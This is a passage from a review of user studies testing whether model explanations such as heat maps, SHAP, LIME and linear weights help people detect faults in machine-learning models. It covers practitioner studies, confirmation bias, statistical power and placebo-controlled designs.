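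In their written descriptions of the networks, 5 of the 12 people with the oracle mentioned on the first task that one network mistook cars for trains and buses, compared with 1 of the 6 without explanations and 3 of the 24 with ordinary heat maps. Im and colleagues conclude that explanations helped people describe the models. On the second task, however, 5 of the 6 people without explanations noticed that blurring never changed the answer when the network had found no vehicle, compared with 3 of the 24 with ordinary maps and 4 of the 12 with the oracle. The maps seem to have led people to interpret single pictures and overlook a simple rule that held for all the pictures.

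### Programs in place of people

The oracle study does not show how much a good reader could have learned from the ordinary maps. Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, address this with simulated users, programs trained to answer the study's questions from the same information a participant sees.

One of their tasks was finding a fault in training data that described adults and whether they earned more than $50,000. In the faulty versions, the researchers replaced the ages of a tenth of the high earners with the average age, 38, as a careless analyst might do with missing values. Crowd workers, 20 for each kind of display, looked at plots of 1,000 predictions and said whether the model's training data had the fault. They practised on 15 cases with feedback and then judged 15 more. The displays showed SHAP scores, LIME scores, predictions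 alone, or the output of a GAM, a model that adds up a separate curve for each feature and so is easy to plot.

| Display | Program | People |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 100% | 67.4% |
| GAM | 100% | 64.4% |
| LIME | 75.9% | 48.0% |
| Predictions only | 67.3% | 40.7% |

These results separate the two causes. LIME's scores contained little information about the fault, since even a program trained to find it did only slightly better with them than with predictions alone, so studying the scores more carefully would not have helped people much. SHAP's scores contained everything necessary, but people used only part of it. They did far worse than the program, though 27 points better than a control group that saw only predictions, a significant difference. SHAP's explanations therefore helped people debug, although the participants had practised on the same fault they were looking for.

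A difference in practice is unlikely to fully explain the gap between the program and people, because a gap also appeared in another of Chen and colleagues' tasks, where both had about the same number of examples. Participants had to say whether a model's output would rise if one feature increased. With LIME, the program reached 94.5 percent after 16 examples, while people reached 69.4 percent after 15. People's scores varied widely because many learned to use the LIME scores and others didn't. SHAP contained the answer in the other task, but it was of little use to the program or people in this one, because a feature's positive SHAP score doesn't mean that raising the feature would raise the output.

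The number of explanations also mattered. With SHAP scores for a single prediction, the program found the missing-values fault only 63.2 percent of the time. With 10 predictions it reached 84 percent, and with 100 it was almost perfect. The evidence of a fault may appear only across several explanations, so an engineer who examines them one at a time may miss it.

Chen and colleagues recommend using simulated users to choose which explanations to test on people. They don't recommend replacing people with simulated users, which don't share human biases. In a follow-up, *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations* (2023), simulated users detected fraud about equally well with three explanation methods. This matched an earlier user study that found no significant difference between the three, though that study had limited statistical power.

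### Traces of a fault that people may not see

In their reply to the 2022 study by Adebayo's group, Cardozo and colleagues used a classifier as the reader. They trained it to predict from an explanation whether the network being explained relied on a planted signal. The Explainer Divergence Score is the classifier's accuracy on explanations from networks left out of its training, where guessing would score 0.5.

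The score comes from information theory. For an ideal classifier, the average error, measured in bits, would be

loss = 1 − D

where D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the explanations from the two kinds of network. D is 0 when the two sets are indistinguishable and 1 when they never overlap. Because bits mean the same thing for a heat map as for a list of training examples, researchers can compare different families of explanation directly. Real classifiers fall short of the ideal, so Cardozo and colleagues report accuracy instead.

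One of their two complaints about the earlier similarity measures is that they don't allow comparisons across families. Known-signal detection, cause for concern and false alarm use a different kind of similarity for each family, so a score of 0.6 for heat maps can't be compared with a score of 0.6 for training examples.

The other complaint is that those measures have no baseline for failure. Cardozo and colleagues built artificial heat maps for networks that sort hearts from ovals, with a stripe as the planted signal. The ideal maps marked exactly what each network used, and the random maps were noise. On known-signal detection, the ideal maps scored 1.00 and the random ones 0.965. On cause for concern, where a high score means that a user can't see the problem, the ideal maps scored 0.991 and the random ones 0.996. If taken at face value, these scores would mean that noise detects the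 stripe nearly as well as a perfect map does, and that a perfect map is useless on pictures without the stripe. By contrast, the Explainer Divergence Score was 0.82 for the ideal maps and 0.51 for the random ones. These results are a serious reason not to read much into the absolute similarity scores of 2022, though they come from simple drawings, and the scores might spread out more on photographs.

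The researchers then tested real methods on two collections of computer-drawn shapes, one flat and one three-dimensional. For each signal (a small square, a stripe, or noise over the whole picture), they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that didn't. They trained the classifier on 70 of each and tested it on the other 30. With heat maps from Integrated Gradients, it scored between 0.72 and 0.83 on the flat shapes and at least 0.98 on the three-dimensional ones. It scored between 0.68 and 0.89 with influential training examples, and between 0.57 and 0.74 with concepts.

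More surprisingly, the classifier succeeded on clean pictures from classes that had never carried the signal. With heat maps of the three-dimensional shapes, it was right at least 98 percent of the time, even though these pictures have no square or stripe to highlight. On the flat shapes, it was right only 59 to 69 percent of the time. Learning a shortcut apparently changes how a network handles unrelated pictures, and the maps show faint traces of the change. The heat map of a clean X-ray might therefore contain evidence about the tag even if none is visible.

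Cardozo and colleagues write that people often can't perceive this information. They tested no participants, so this is their own judgement from looking at the maps. Their result shows that the explanations contained the information but, unlike Chen's comparison, doesn't measure what people would have missed.

The engineer with the knee model also could not easily use such a classifier. The researchers trained it on 140 networks whose faults they already knew, but she has only one network and doesn't know its fault. To build a training set, she would first have to choose a signal, and she could then test her model for that signal directly.

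### Exact weights, local highlights and a list of words

*Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) gives a better example of a faithful explanation than the oracle. A linear text classifier adds up one weight for each word, so highlighting words by weight shows what the model uses, without approximation.

The study had 173 crowd workers and two models that classify hotel reviews as genuine or fake. People get this right only about 60 percent of the time, so participants could not rely on knowing the answer. They first guessed how the model would classify each review. They then had three minutes to edit the text to lower the model's confidence without changing what the review conveyed about the hotel. They saw the confidence change as they typed. Highlights appeared in the 20 practice reviews but not in the 10 test reviews.

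The linear model's exact weights did not help people predict its verdicts. People who saw them were right 54.5 percent of the time, against 53.1 percent for the control group without explanations and 50 percent for random guessing. The weights did help with editing while they were on the screen. During practice, people with weights lowered the model's confidence by 21.3 points, and people without them lowered it by 8.0. In the test, the reductions were 8.9 and 5.9 points. Arora and colleagues call that last difference significant, but the interval in their table of estimates runs from −0.2 to 6.0, so the lasting benefit is uncertain. Because the weights were exact, unfaithfulness can't explain the weak results. People found it hard to turn correct highlights on 20 reviews into a general idea of how the model works.

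The other model was BERT. The researchers explained its verdicts with LIME, with Integrated Gradients, and with a linear model trained to imitate BERT's verdicts on 13,700 further reviews. The linear model matched those verdicts 88.2 percent of the time, and the researchers highlighted words according to its weights. One group also saw a list of the 20 words that counted most towards each verdict.

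| Shown during practice | Confidence lowered in practice | Confidence lowered in test | Verdicts reversed in test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.7 points | 9.2 points | 12.4% |
| LIME | 10.2 | 6.1 | 7.7% |
| Integrated Gradients | 16.5 | 10.4 | 13.6% |
| Imitator's weights | 22.6 | 14.9 | 21.3% |
| Imitator's weights and word list | 29.9 | 23.6 | 31.6% |

In the test, only the group with the word list clearly beat the control, by an estimated 14.3 points (interval 8.7 to 19.9). The gain from the imitator's weights alone was 5.0 points, and its interval includes zero.

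LIME seems to have failed for a different reason than the exact weights did. People followed its highlights. The top fifth of highlighted words received 57 percent of their first deletions and 67 percent of their first substitutions, compared with 20 percent if edits had been spread evenly. But changing those words lowered BERT's confidence less than changing the words highlighted by the imitator or Integrated Gradients, so this failure lies mostly with the explanation.

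The word list came from a model that disagreed with BERT on more than a tenth of the reviews, and it shows which words are associated with BERT's predictions rather than how BERT processes the words. It probably worked because people could learn 40 words that apply to every review instead of inferring a pattern from scattered highlights. About one edit in five used a word from the list, during both practice and the test. Engineers want to know how a model behaves in general, so such a summary may be more useful to them than a precise account of one prediction.

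### Similar pictures against heat maps

An explanation can also be useful while revealing very little about a model's reasons. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked 320 lay people whether a network had labelled photographs correctly. Everyone saw the label and the network's confidence. Some also saw a heat map, and others saw the three training pictures with the same label whose representations inside the network were most similar to the photograph's. One group's heat maps came from a program that finds the most conspicuous object without using the network.

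On photographs of everyday things, people with the three similar pictures were right 76.1 percent of the time, compared with 72.6 percent for Grad-CAM users, 72.1 percent for users of the model-blind map and 72.4 percent for people without any explanation. If a bird labelled "bee eater" looks nothing like three real bee eaters, anyone can see the label is wrong. The heat map usually outlined the bird whether the label was right or wrong.

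The advantage disappeared on a set of pictures of 120 dog breeds that included some deliberately altered to fool the network. People shown similar pictures as explanations scored 57.2 percent, and people without explanations scored 61.7 percent, because three dogs of nearly the right breed made a wrong label look convincing. On unaltered dog pictures, weighted to match how often easy and hard ones occur in practice, people shown similar pictures again did best.

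Nguyen and colleagues also report that automatic scores for heat maps hardly correlate with people's accuracy, with a highest correlation of 0.22. This result is limited evidence about faithfulness, because the scores measure how well a map overlaps with a box that a person drew around the object. A faithful map of the husky classifier would score badly because it would mark the snow.

People did about as well with the model-blind map as with Grad-CAM, so whatever Grad-CAM revealed about the network made no measurable difference to them. In Colin and colleagues' husky task, by contrast, Grad-CAM helped people a great deal and the sham map did not help them. The results probably differ because knowing which parts of an image a network used is essential for predicting a biased classifier's output but nearly irrelevant to deciding whether a bird is a bee eater. The engineer who wonders whether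 her knee model relies on a tag also needs to know what the network used, so the success of similar pictures gives her little reason to give up heat maps.

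## Studies of practitioners: expertise and confirmation bias

Many participants in the experiments so far were crowd workers or mailing-list volunteers, and few of them repair models for a living. Someone who believes in explanations can therefore respond to a negative result by arguing that a professional would have found the fault.

Expertise could explain the conflicting results only if explanations helped professionals more than novices. Suppose novices find 20 percent of planted faults without explanations and 30 percent with them, while professionals find 50 and 60 percent. The professionals are much better at debugging, but the explanations add ten points in both groups. A study that compares the gains needs four groups, because both novices and professionals have to be tested with and without explanations. The main studies of practitioners don't have those groups, but they do show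 what professionals do with explanations and where they go wrong.

### How practitioners look for faults at work

Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2023), in *Faulty or Ready?*, interviewed 18 people with at least three years' experience in companies or public organisations such as hospitals. In an imaginary assignment, each participant had to decide whether a network left behind by an intern was ready for use. The network sorted photographs of rooms into kitchens, bedrooms and so on, to help blind people. The researchers built in clues, such as training pictures that came from the web and looked professional, unlike the snapshots that users would take at home.

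Participants mostly began with the errors shown in the model's confusion matrix, a table of how often the model mistakes each class for another. The least experienced didn't think that a model's features could be wrong, or didn't know how to check. Among those with more experience in computer vision, three quarters discussed looking for hidden faults only after the interviewer prompted them. One participant said, "If something hits 99.9% accuracy, I don't look at the saliency maps anymore." The X-ray model that relies on a hospital tag could easily be accurate enough for this participant to skip that check.

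Saliency maps were almost the only explanations that participants mentioned using. Some examined them to find out why the network had got a picture wrong, and experts also used the general shape of the maps to judge whether the network had memorised its training pictures. Others looked at a few maps as a last check after settling on a model, or showed them to clients to explain why a successful model worked. In these last two uses, practitioners already thought well of the model before they turned to the maps.

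Only three of the 18 participants tested their suspicions directly, for instance by masking part of a picture and watching the output. The others usually changed the data or the model and looked for an improvement. This is a weak test, because extra training pictures can raise accuracy even if the suspicion was wrong.

The interviews suggest that the blinded condition of the 2022 study is close to ordinary work, since most practitioners don't set out to look for shortcuts. But the practitioners were only saying what they would do with an imaginary model, and they may be more or less careful with a real one.

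### Eighteen practitioners and a bird classifier

The same group had already watched 18 practitioners each spend an hour debugging a faulty network that recognised ten species of birds (Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues, 2022, *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification*). Six had built at most one computer-vision model, five had less than four years' experience of building them, and seven had more.

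The researchers planted the bugs through their choice of pictures:

- Every training picture of a Gila woodpecker contained a cactus, and no other training picture did. The network learned the cactus and failed on test pictures without one.
- The training pictures of pine grosbeaks gave only a partial view of the species, so the network learned to look for red. Males are red, but females are yellow, and it often mistook them for American goldfinches.
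- The monk parakeet was the only green bird, so the network learned just the colour.
- Hooded mergansers appeared on water in both the training and the test pictures. The network relied on the water and still got the species right.
- The training pictures came from the web and differed from those that users would take.

Participants explored the network with an interactive tool that included SmoothGrad heat maps and a written summary of what the maps highlighted across many pictures. To make the summary, crowd workers named the highlighted parts, and a program counted how often each name, such as "cactus", appeared with each answer. Participants could also open the pictures behind any cell of the confusion matrix, search for a feature, and read which features a bird expert would use.

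Participants earned one point for identifying a bug and proposing a suitable correction, and half a point for describing the bug well without proposing a suitable correction. They averaged 3.5 points, and the best scored 7. Two thirds of the 18 participants identified bugs.

These scores reflect some help from the researchers, who discussed four specific failures with participants after letting them explore on their own. Participants did not think of hidden failures, such as the reliance on water, until someone prompted them. Part of their success may therefore come from knowing there was something to find, as in the warned group of the 2022 experiment.

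The inexperienced participants who found one bug or none did not know where to begin, how to proceed or what corrections to consider. After the researchers described how other people had used the explanations, these participants went on to find bugs. Three of the seven most experienced participants also found fewer than two bugs. They did not want to debug by looking at the model's features, and one cared only about errors the model makes with high confidence. The researchers left these three out of their plots, which makes the advantage of experience look larger than it was.

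Some participants reported bugs that didn't exist. They assumed that whatever a saliency map highlighted on a correctly labelled bird must be a good feature, then treated different highlights on a mislabelled bird as the fault. Others formed a theory from a few pictures and did not check it. Only two of the 18 participants asked how the maps were computed, and none considered that the highlighted pixels might contain noise.

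All 18 participants had the whole tool, so the study can't show how much the explanations contributed. Anyone who opened the misclassified grosbeaks would have seen, without a heat map, that they were yellow and the others were red. The water is better evidence that explanations help, because no error pointed to it. Some participants noticed irrelevant highlights on correctly labelled pictures while investigating something else, and others spotted words like "water" in the written summary. Balayn and colleagues observed that participants tested their hypotheses more thoroughly than the practitioners interviewed for the tool's design. Those practitioners had discussed a different, imaginary model, so the comparison is only suggestive.

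### Data scientists who misread their charts

People can check an explanation of a bird classifier against a picture, but many data scientists work with tables, where they see only charts of numbers. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues studied how these data scientists use two popular tools, SHAP and the curve-based GAM.

They first interviewed six data scientists at a large technology company about common problems in their work. They then built those problems into a dataset on adults' incomes and observed 11 data scientists from a similar company. Six used a GAM and five used SHAP. Each had a tutorial, time to explore, and ten questions to answer about the data and the model.

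| Problem | How it appeared | Noticed by |
|---|---|---|
| Missing values | Age replaced by 38 for a tenth of the high earners | 4 of 11 |
| Duplicate categories | Three names for federal employees | 1 of 11 |
| Redundant features | Education included in two forms | 3 of 11 |
| Arbitrary categories | Weekly hours grouped into four broad bands | 3 of 11 |
| Outdated data | A question on whether a model trained on 1994 data would still work | 10 of 11 |
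| Too little evidence | A request for improvements based on 20 misclassified people | 8 of 11 |

A reader can suspect that a model trained on 1994 incomes is out of date without seeing a chart. On the first four problems, which a careful reader might catch in the charts, participants succeeded 11 times out of 44. Even that figure is generous, because Kaur and colleagues counted any sign of confusion or suspicion, or a wish for more tests, as a success. Participants still rated their confidence in their understanding at 5.6 out of 7.

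The missing values are the same fault that Chen and colleagues later used with crowd workers, and they left an obvious spike in the chart at age 38. One data scientist saw it and wrote, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Another ran a statistical test on the ages, found that it agreed with SHAP, and gave the highest confidence rating. But the test used the altered data too, so the agreement was not evidence that the data were sound. Several trusted the tools because they were popular and publicly available. Two instead largely gave up on their tool when it did not explain its numbers clearly.

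A larger survey of 197 people with machine-learning experience tested how much the content of the charts mattered. Some saw the real explanations, while others saw a version in which the researchers had rearranged the feature names so that the least important features appeared most important.

People who saw the scrambled charts were less confident that the model was reasonable, so they hadn't ignored the content. But they were no less confident that the explanations were reasonable, and they did not rate the model as significantly less ready for use. Few people in any group said they suspected a problem with the data, the model or the tool. Overall, about two thirds gave the model a favourable rating for readiness, 14.2 percent were neutral and 18.3 percent gave it a low rating.

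Their comments suggest why they accepted meaningless explanations so easily. One person who saw scrambled SHAP charts said it made "actual sense" that a college education, a full-time private-sector job, a civilian spouse and being white were signs of a high income. Another, who saw real charts, reasoned that widowed people would earn more because they inherit assets. People can think of a story like this for almost any list of features, so finding one is poor evidence that a model is sound.

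Most people also had a more basic problem, which was that they could not accurately say what the scores on the charts' axes meant. Only 5.6 percent could for explanations of a single prediction, and 1.9 percent could for the other two kinds of chart. Around half did not understand the charts at all, and many of them mistook the scores for the model's predictions. GAM users answered questions about the charts more accurately than SHAP users and with less mental effort. The format may not be the only reason, because the two tools explained different models.

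Experience helped a little. People who had used machine learning for longer read the charts more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model. Kaur and colleagues call the correlation between experience and confidence in the model strong, but it was −0.27, which accounts for only about 7 percent of the variation, and they had not planned this analysis. There were also exceptions, such as a participant with two months' experience who worried about the spike in the late thirties and one with four years' experience who saw no warning signs in scrambled charts.

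Neither part of the study had a group that worked without explanations. The results therefore show that data scientists misread these tools, but not whether they would have found more faults without them.

### Three kinds of expertise

"Expert" can mean someone who knows machine learning, someone who knows the subject, or someone who knows the explanation method. A person can easily have one kind of knowledge without the others, and each would help at a different point in debugging.

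People who understand machine learning know that an accurate model can have a serious fault, where to look for it and how to repair it. This knowledge should matter most when nobody has warned them of a fault. The inexperienced practitioners who didn't know where to start lacked it. But it isn't always enough, since some of the most experienced people in both of Balayn's studies showed little interest in a model's features as long as its answers were right.

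Deciding whether a signal is spurious requires subject knowledge. An engineer can see from a map that a network relies on a cactus, but Gila woodpeckers do nest in cacti, so someone has to decide whether the network should use that fact. None of the participants in the bird study was a bird expert, so the researchers put the relevant facts on a page in the tool. Two participants worked out that the network had missed the difference in body colour between two woodpeckers, but they never opened the page on grosbeaks, where they would have learned that the females are yellow. One practitioner who worked with medical images knew that such models can pick up part of a pacemaker and said they would immediately search for features of that kind, which a person without medical experience would be unlikely to suspect.

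People who know how the explanation method works can tell what a highlight or a score means, and when it means little. A radiologist might recognise a highlighted tag immediately and reject the model, unaware that SmoothGrad also highlights tags in models that don't use them. An engineer who knew this would test the model directly before deciding. Of the three kinds of knowledge, this one looks the easiest to teach, since the short hints in the bird study seem to have worked. But Kaur's participants had tutorials and still couldn't explain the axes, so giving people a description of the method is probably not enough.

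### When a map confirms what the reader already believes

Suppose an engineer thinks well of her knee model and opens a heat map that highlights the joint. This is what she would expect from a sound model, so she takes it as proof that the model reasons properly. She has left out how often a faulty model would produce the same map. Probability theory gives the correct adjustment:

odds after = odds before × P(joint highlighted | sound model) ÷ P(joint highlighted | faulty model)

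Suppose she is 80 percent sure that the model is sound, or odds of 4 to 1. Suppose also that, on X-rays without a tag, the map highlights the joint 90 percent of the time if the model is sound and 80 percent of the time if it relies on tags. After she sees a map that highlights the joint, the odds become 4 × 0.9 ÷ 0.8, or 4.5 to 1, so her confidence should rise from 80 to about 82 percent. If she becomes nearly certain, the map has made her overconfident even though it was faithful.

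People with automation bias accept a system's output even when it contradicts their own view, whereas people with confirmation bias accept it mainly when it agrees with them. The data scientist who accepted an unexplained spike because it appeared on the chart showed something closer to automation bias.

Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024), in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, tried to measure confirmation bias in 28 pathology experts, most of whom had at least 15 years' experience. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later they repeated the task with an AI system's estimate on the screen, along with sample cells and coloured dots showing what the system had detected. They did half of each round against a ten-second timer.

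The researchers looked at cases where an expert's first and final estimates were both wrong by more than five percentage points. They fitted a weighted sum to the final estimates:

final estimate ≈ constant + a × first estimate + b × AI estimate

When the AI's estimate was within 15 points of the expert's own and wrong in the same direction, the weights were a = 0.25 and b = 0.60. When it was further away, they were 0.47 and 0.43. The experts seem to have given the AI more weight when its error was similar to theirs. They were also more confident in those cases (3.87 versus 3.24 on a five-point scale).

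The size of this effect is uncertain. A different measure of reliance, on which 0 means ignoring the AI and 1 means adopting its answer, was 0.55 for the close estimates and 0.49 for the distant ones, a much smaller difference. The two sets of cases were also selected differently, because only the close cases had to have all the errors in the same direction. When the expert's and the AI's numbers are always near each other, a regression can't easily separate their effects on the final answer. Nobody repeated the task without the AI, so it is unclear how much the estimates would have changed without it. Becoming more confident when a second opinion agrees is often reasonable, but it did harm here because both opinions were wrong in the same way.

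Experience may work in opposite directions for the two biases. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) appears to analyse the same experiment, so its results are not an independent replication. In about 7 percent of cases, experts abandoned a correct estimate after wrong advice from the AI. Those with more professional experience relied less on the AI, which protects them from bad advice, but similar independence could lead them to dismiss good evidence. Bashkirova and Krpan, cited in Rosbach and colleagues' 2024 paper, found that psychologists who rated their own expertise more highly were more sceptical of AI suggestions that contradicted them.

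The same paper summarises work by Wysocki and colleagues that deals more directly with explanations. Participants deciding whether to admit or discharge COVID-19 patients used a model's explanations to justify decisions they had already made, and kept their views when the explanations contradicted them.

The experts in all these medical studies had an opinion about a patient or a sample, whereas in debugging the opinion that matters is about the model. There is little direct evidence of confirmation bias in that setting. In the bird study, one participant decided that the network relied on colour for most species, looked at other birds, took them as confirmation and stopped searching. The theory was partly right, since the network did rely on red and on green, which may be why the other birds seemed to confirm it. In Kaur's study, people made sense of scrambled charts, but the researchers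 hadn't measured what the participants believed about the model beforehand.

Researchers could vary that belief directly by telling half of a group of radiologists that a model had done well in trials and the other half that it had caused problems, then showing both halves the same maps. If the first half found the maps more reassuring, the difference would measure how much a prior opinion changes the way people read an explanation.

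### Would experts reverse the negative results?

Training in machine learning is not enough to ensure that people can debug models with explanations. Most of the testers in the 2020 dog-breed study had some experience with machine learning, as did many participants in the blinded study and everyone in the oracle study by Im and colleagues. All three studies reported disappointing results, although none was designed to compare trained with untrained people. Training isn't necessary either. The husky participants had it and succeeded, but crowd workers without it also succeeded in repairing the newsgroup classifier, a task for which knowing the subject was enough.

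Studies have tested subject specialists less. Explanations failed to help the fraud analysts, but the analysts were judging transactions, not looking for a fault in the model. An informative test of the X-ray model would compare how well radiologists and lay people find a tag they have not been told about, with and without heat maps for each group.

Even then, the outcome should depend on whether the maps contain the information radiologists need. Expertise could help more with the missing ages, because Chen and colleagues' program detected that fault from SHAP's scores, while most of the data scientists in Kaur's study overlooked it.

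## Sample size, comparison groups and outcome measures

Chance alone can make two studies disagree. If an explanation method helps people a little, one small group may do much better with it while another does no better, and the two papers will reach opposite conclusions. The husky test had only 27 participants, so chance may have affected its result.

### How firm the husky result is

After participants saw LIME's explanations, the number who trusted the husky classifier fell from 10 to 3. Ribeiro and colleagues published only these totals, so readers can't tell how many people changed their minds. Seven may have stopped trusting the classifier while nobody started, or all ten may have stopped while three others started.

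A sign test looks only at the people who changed their answer. If the second round had no effect, each change would be equally likely to go either way, and the chance of seven changes all going the same way would be 2 × (1/2)⁷, or about 0.016. This is the p-value, the chance of a split at least this lopsided if there were no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05. Ten changes against three give a p-value of about 0.09, which is above that threshold.

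| Outcome | Fewest changes that fit the totals | p-value | Most changes that fit the totals | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 7 against 0 | 0.016 | 10 against 3 | 0.09 |
| Named snow or background | 13 against 0 | 0.0002 | 15 against 2 | 0.002 |

The result for naming the snow therefore holds however individual people changed their answers between rounds. The fall in trust is significant only if no more than one person began to trust the classifier in the second round. If eight people lost trust and one gained it, p = 0.04, but if nine lost it and two gained it, p = 0.07. It seems unlikely that many people would gain trust from a cut-out picture of snow, but it is possible given the published numbers.

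A small p-value shows that the answers changed, not that LIME changed them, because the test had no control group.

### How many people a study needs

Suppose researchers repeat the husky test with two separate groups, one with explanations and one without. Suppose also that, in the wider population, 37 percent of people trust the classifier without explanations and 11 percent with them, the same rates as in the original test. A standard approximation of the study's power is

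h = 2·arcsin√p₁ − 2·arcsin√p₂

power ≈ Φ(h·√(n/2) − 1.96)

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, n is the number of people in each group, and Φ converts a score into a probability using the normal curve. The arcsine adjusts for the fact that a gap of ten points is easier to detect near 0 or 100 percent than near 50.

Here h is 1.31 − 0.68, or 0.63. With 27 people per group, √(27/2) is 3.67, so the score is 0.63 × 3.67 − 1.96, or about 0.35, and the power is about 64 percent. More than a third of such studies would miss an effect that cuts trust by more than two thirds. Reaching the usual target of 80 percent power requires about 40 people per group. If the effect is half as large on the arcsine scale (37 percent against 23), it requires about 160, because halving the effect quadruples the number needed.

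Few studies have had groups of that size. The table shows how likely each study would have been to detect these two effects if every participant had answered a single yes-or-no question about trust.

| People per group | Study with groups of about this size | 37% against 11% | 37% against 23% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Im and colleagues' oracle study | 19% | 8% |
| 20 | Chen and colleagues' missing-values task | 51% | 17% |
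| 25 | Arora and colleagues' hotel reviews | 60% | 20% |
| 30 | Colin and colleagues' husky task | 68% | 23% |
| 100 | Casper and colleagues' trojan surveys | 99% | 60% |

These figures understate what the studies could detect, because most of the studies scored each person on many questions, and an average of many answers is less noisy than a single answer. Even so, six people per group are too few to distinguish a useful method from a useless one.

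Small samples can produce false successes as well as false failures. With 27 people per group, an observed difference is significant only if h is at least 0.53. If the true effect is the smaller one (h = 0.31), every study that finds a significant benefit will overstate it by a factor of at least 1.7. If researchers mostly publish significant results, early studies will make a method look better than it is, and later, larger studies will seem to contradict them.

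Some studies are still very small. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) tested its debugging method with six computer science graduate students, who each marked which concepts looked spurious in four tasks. A sample of six can show that a procedure is workable, but it can't give a reliable estimate of how well it works.

### A large study of transparent models

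If studies missed a benefit because their samples were small, large studies should detect it. In the largest study in this literature, *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ran four experiments with a total of 3,800 lay people. They registered their hypotheses in advance and chose sample sizes that gave them at least an 80 percent chance of detecting the differences they were looking for. In the first experiment, that was a difference of $50,000 in people's price estimates.

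Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model that adds up weighted features. Everyone saw the same predictions, and some participants also saw the model's weights, such as $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. The model calculates its predictions directly from these weights, so they were a perfectly faithful explanation.

A few of the apartments were unusual. One had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model added $700,000 for the second and third bathrooms because it doesn't account for the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms. People who could see the weights had enough information to notice that this made no sense. The table shows how well they corrected the price, compared with people who saw only the predictions.

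| Experiment | People | What was different | With the weights visible, people corrected the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | Actual New York prices | Less |
| 2 | 750 | Prices cut to a tenth | Less |
| 3 | 1,000 | People first gave their own estimate, before they met the model | About equally |
| 4 | 800 | Half the people got a message pointing out the unusual apartments | Less without the message, about equally with it |

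Lack of statistical power can't explain these results. The first experiment had about 250 people per group, enough for a 94 percent chance of detecting even the smaller of the two husky effects. Three of the four experiments found a significant difference in the wrong direction.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the weights overloaded people, who studied the numbers and overlooked the odd apartment. The third and fourth experiments fit this account, because the harm disappeared when people had thought about the apartment first or were told in a message to look at it, though the weights did not help in either case.

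The experiments are limited as evidence about debugging because the participants were lay people correcting individual prices, and nobody asked them whether the model had a fault. A model with two or eight visible weights is also very different from a heat map of a deep network. The result is still a serious problem for anyone who expects a large enough sample to reveal a benefit, but it doesn't show that explanations in general are useless.

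Large samples can make trivial effects statistically significant. In the first experiment, people who saw the weights of the two-feature model were more confident in its predictions than people who saw only the predictions of the eight-feature model (p < 0.001). The difference was only a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, and it was not significant in the second experiment. Both groups also followed the predictions equally closely.

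Other studies are much smaller, and money is only part of the reason. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues paid flat rates that come to about $7,300 before fees for 3,800 participants. Arora and colleagues spent about $4,000 on 173 people, who did a much longer task. Researchers can afford large numbers of lay people if the task is short, but not large numbers of radiologists or machine-learning engineers, whose performance matters most for debugging.

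### Placebo explanations

A study's findings also depend on what the comparison group sees. The weakest design compares the same people before and after they see explanations, as the husky test did. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) describes that test as having a control setting in which people see only predictions, but this setting was the same participants' first round.

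A separate group without explanations removes the effect of a second look, but any chart on the screen, whatever it contains, might still make people take the task more seriously. Researchers can check for this with a placebo, an explanation with no information about the model, such as Colin and colleagues' sham map. *Play MNIST For Me!* (2020) studied a program that reads handwritten digits. The explanations were example images with human labels, and the control group saw three unrelated digits with their labels.

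The most informative placebo study is *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (Dinu, Bigham and Kolter, 2020). Each of its 796 crowd workers made ten choices between two models that predict the price of Airbnb listings in New York, one trained on New York listings and the other on Los Angeles listings. The Los Angeles model did better on held-back data from its own city but worse on New York listings, so workers had to spot the problem from bar charts of the features that were important to each model.

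In the placebo group, the bars had random lengths. The other groups saw SHAP scores for a complex model or the weights of a simple one, either ridge or lasso regression. Half the workers saw charts based on 19 numeric features ("dense" data), and half saw charts that could also include eight more features, such as the type of room ("sparse" data).

| Chart | Right choices, dense data | Right choices, sparse data |
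|---|---|---|
| Random (placebo) | 49.5% | 60.2% |
| Ridge weights | 55.1% | 46.7% |
| Lasso weights | 54.1% | 54.3% |
| SHAP scores | 52.6% | 69.5% |

A random chart can't help anyone, so the 60.2 percent needs another explanation. The screen also displayed each model's error on the listing. Always choosing the model with the smaller error would have been right on five of the ten dense listings and six of the ten sparse ones, almost exactly the placebo scores. Workers were told not to rely on the displayed errors, but Dinu and colleagues think they are the likely cause, though confirming this would take another experiment.

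SHAP's 69.5 percent is almost 20 points better than a coin toss, but only about 9 points better than the result for people who saw the placebo, a meaningless chart. Workers who saw ridge weights on sparse data did 13.5 points worse than the placebo group, so they would have been better off ignoring their charts.

Even the gain of 9 points may not be due to SHAP alone, because the groups judged different pairs of models. On sparse data, the two models behind the SHAP charts had accuracy scores of 0.65 and 0.29, while the two ridge models had 0.61 and 0.46. The larger difference between the SHAP models should make the better one easier to identify. On dense data, the two ridge models scored 0.448 and 0.440. With so little difference between them, results near 50 percent are weak evidence of how well the charts work.

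### Many people, few examples

Dinu and colleagues also estimated how much the answers depended on the particular person and the particular listing. They modelled the chance of a right choice as

P(right) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(a + b + c))

where a is the person's ability, b is how easy the listing is, and c combines the effects of the chart, the data and the person's background. The listings differed a great deal. By the study's most cautious estimate, b had a standard deviation of 0.59. For a person who would be right half the time on an average listing, one that is easier by that amount raises the chance to 64 percent, and one that is harder lowers it to 36 percent. Very few of the other effects in the model were that large.

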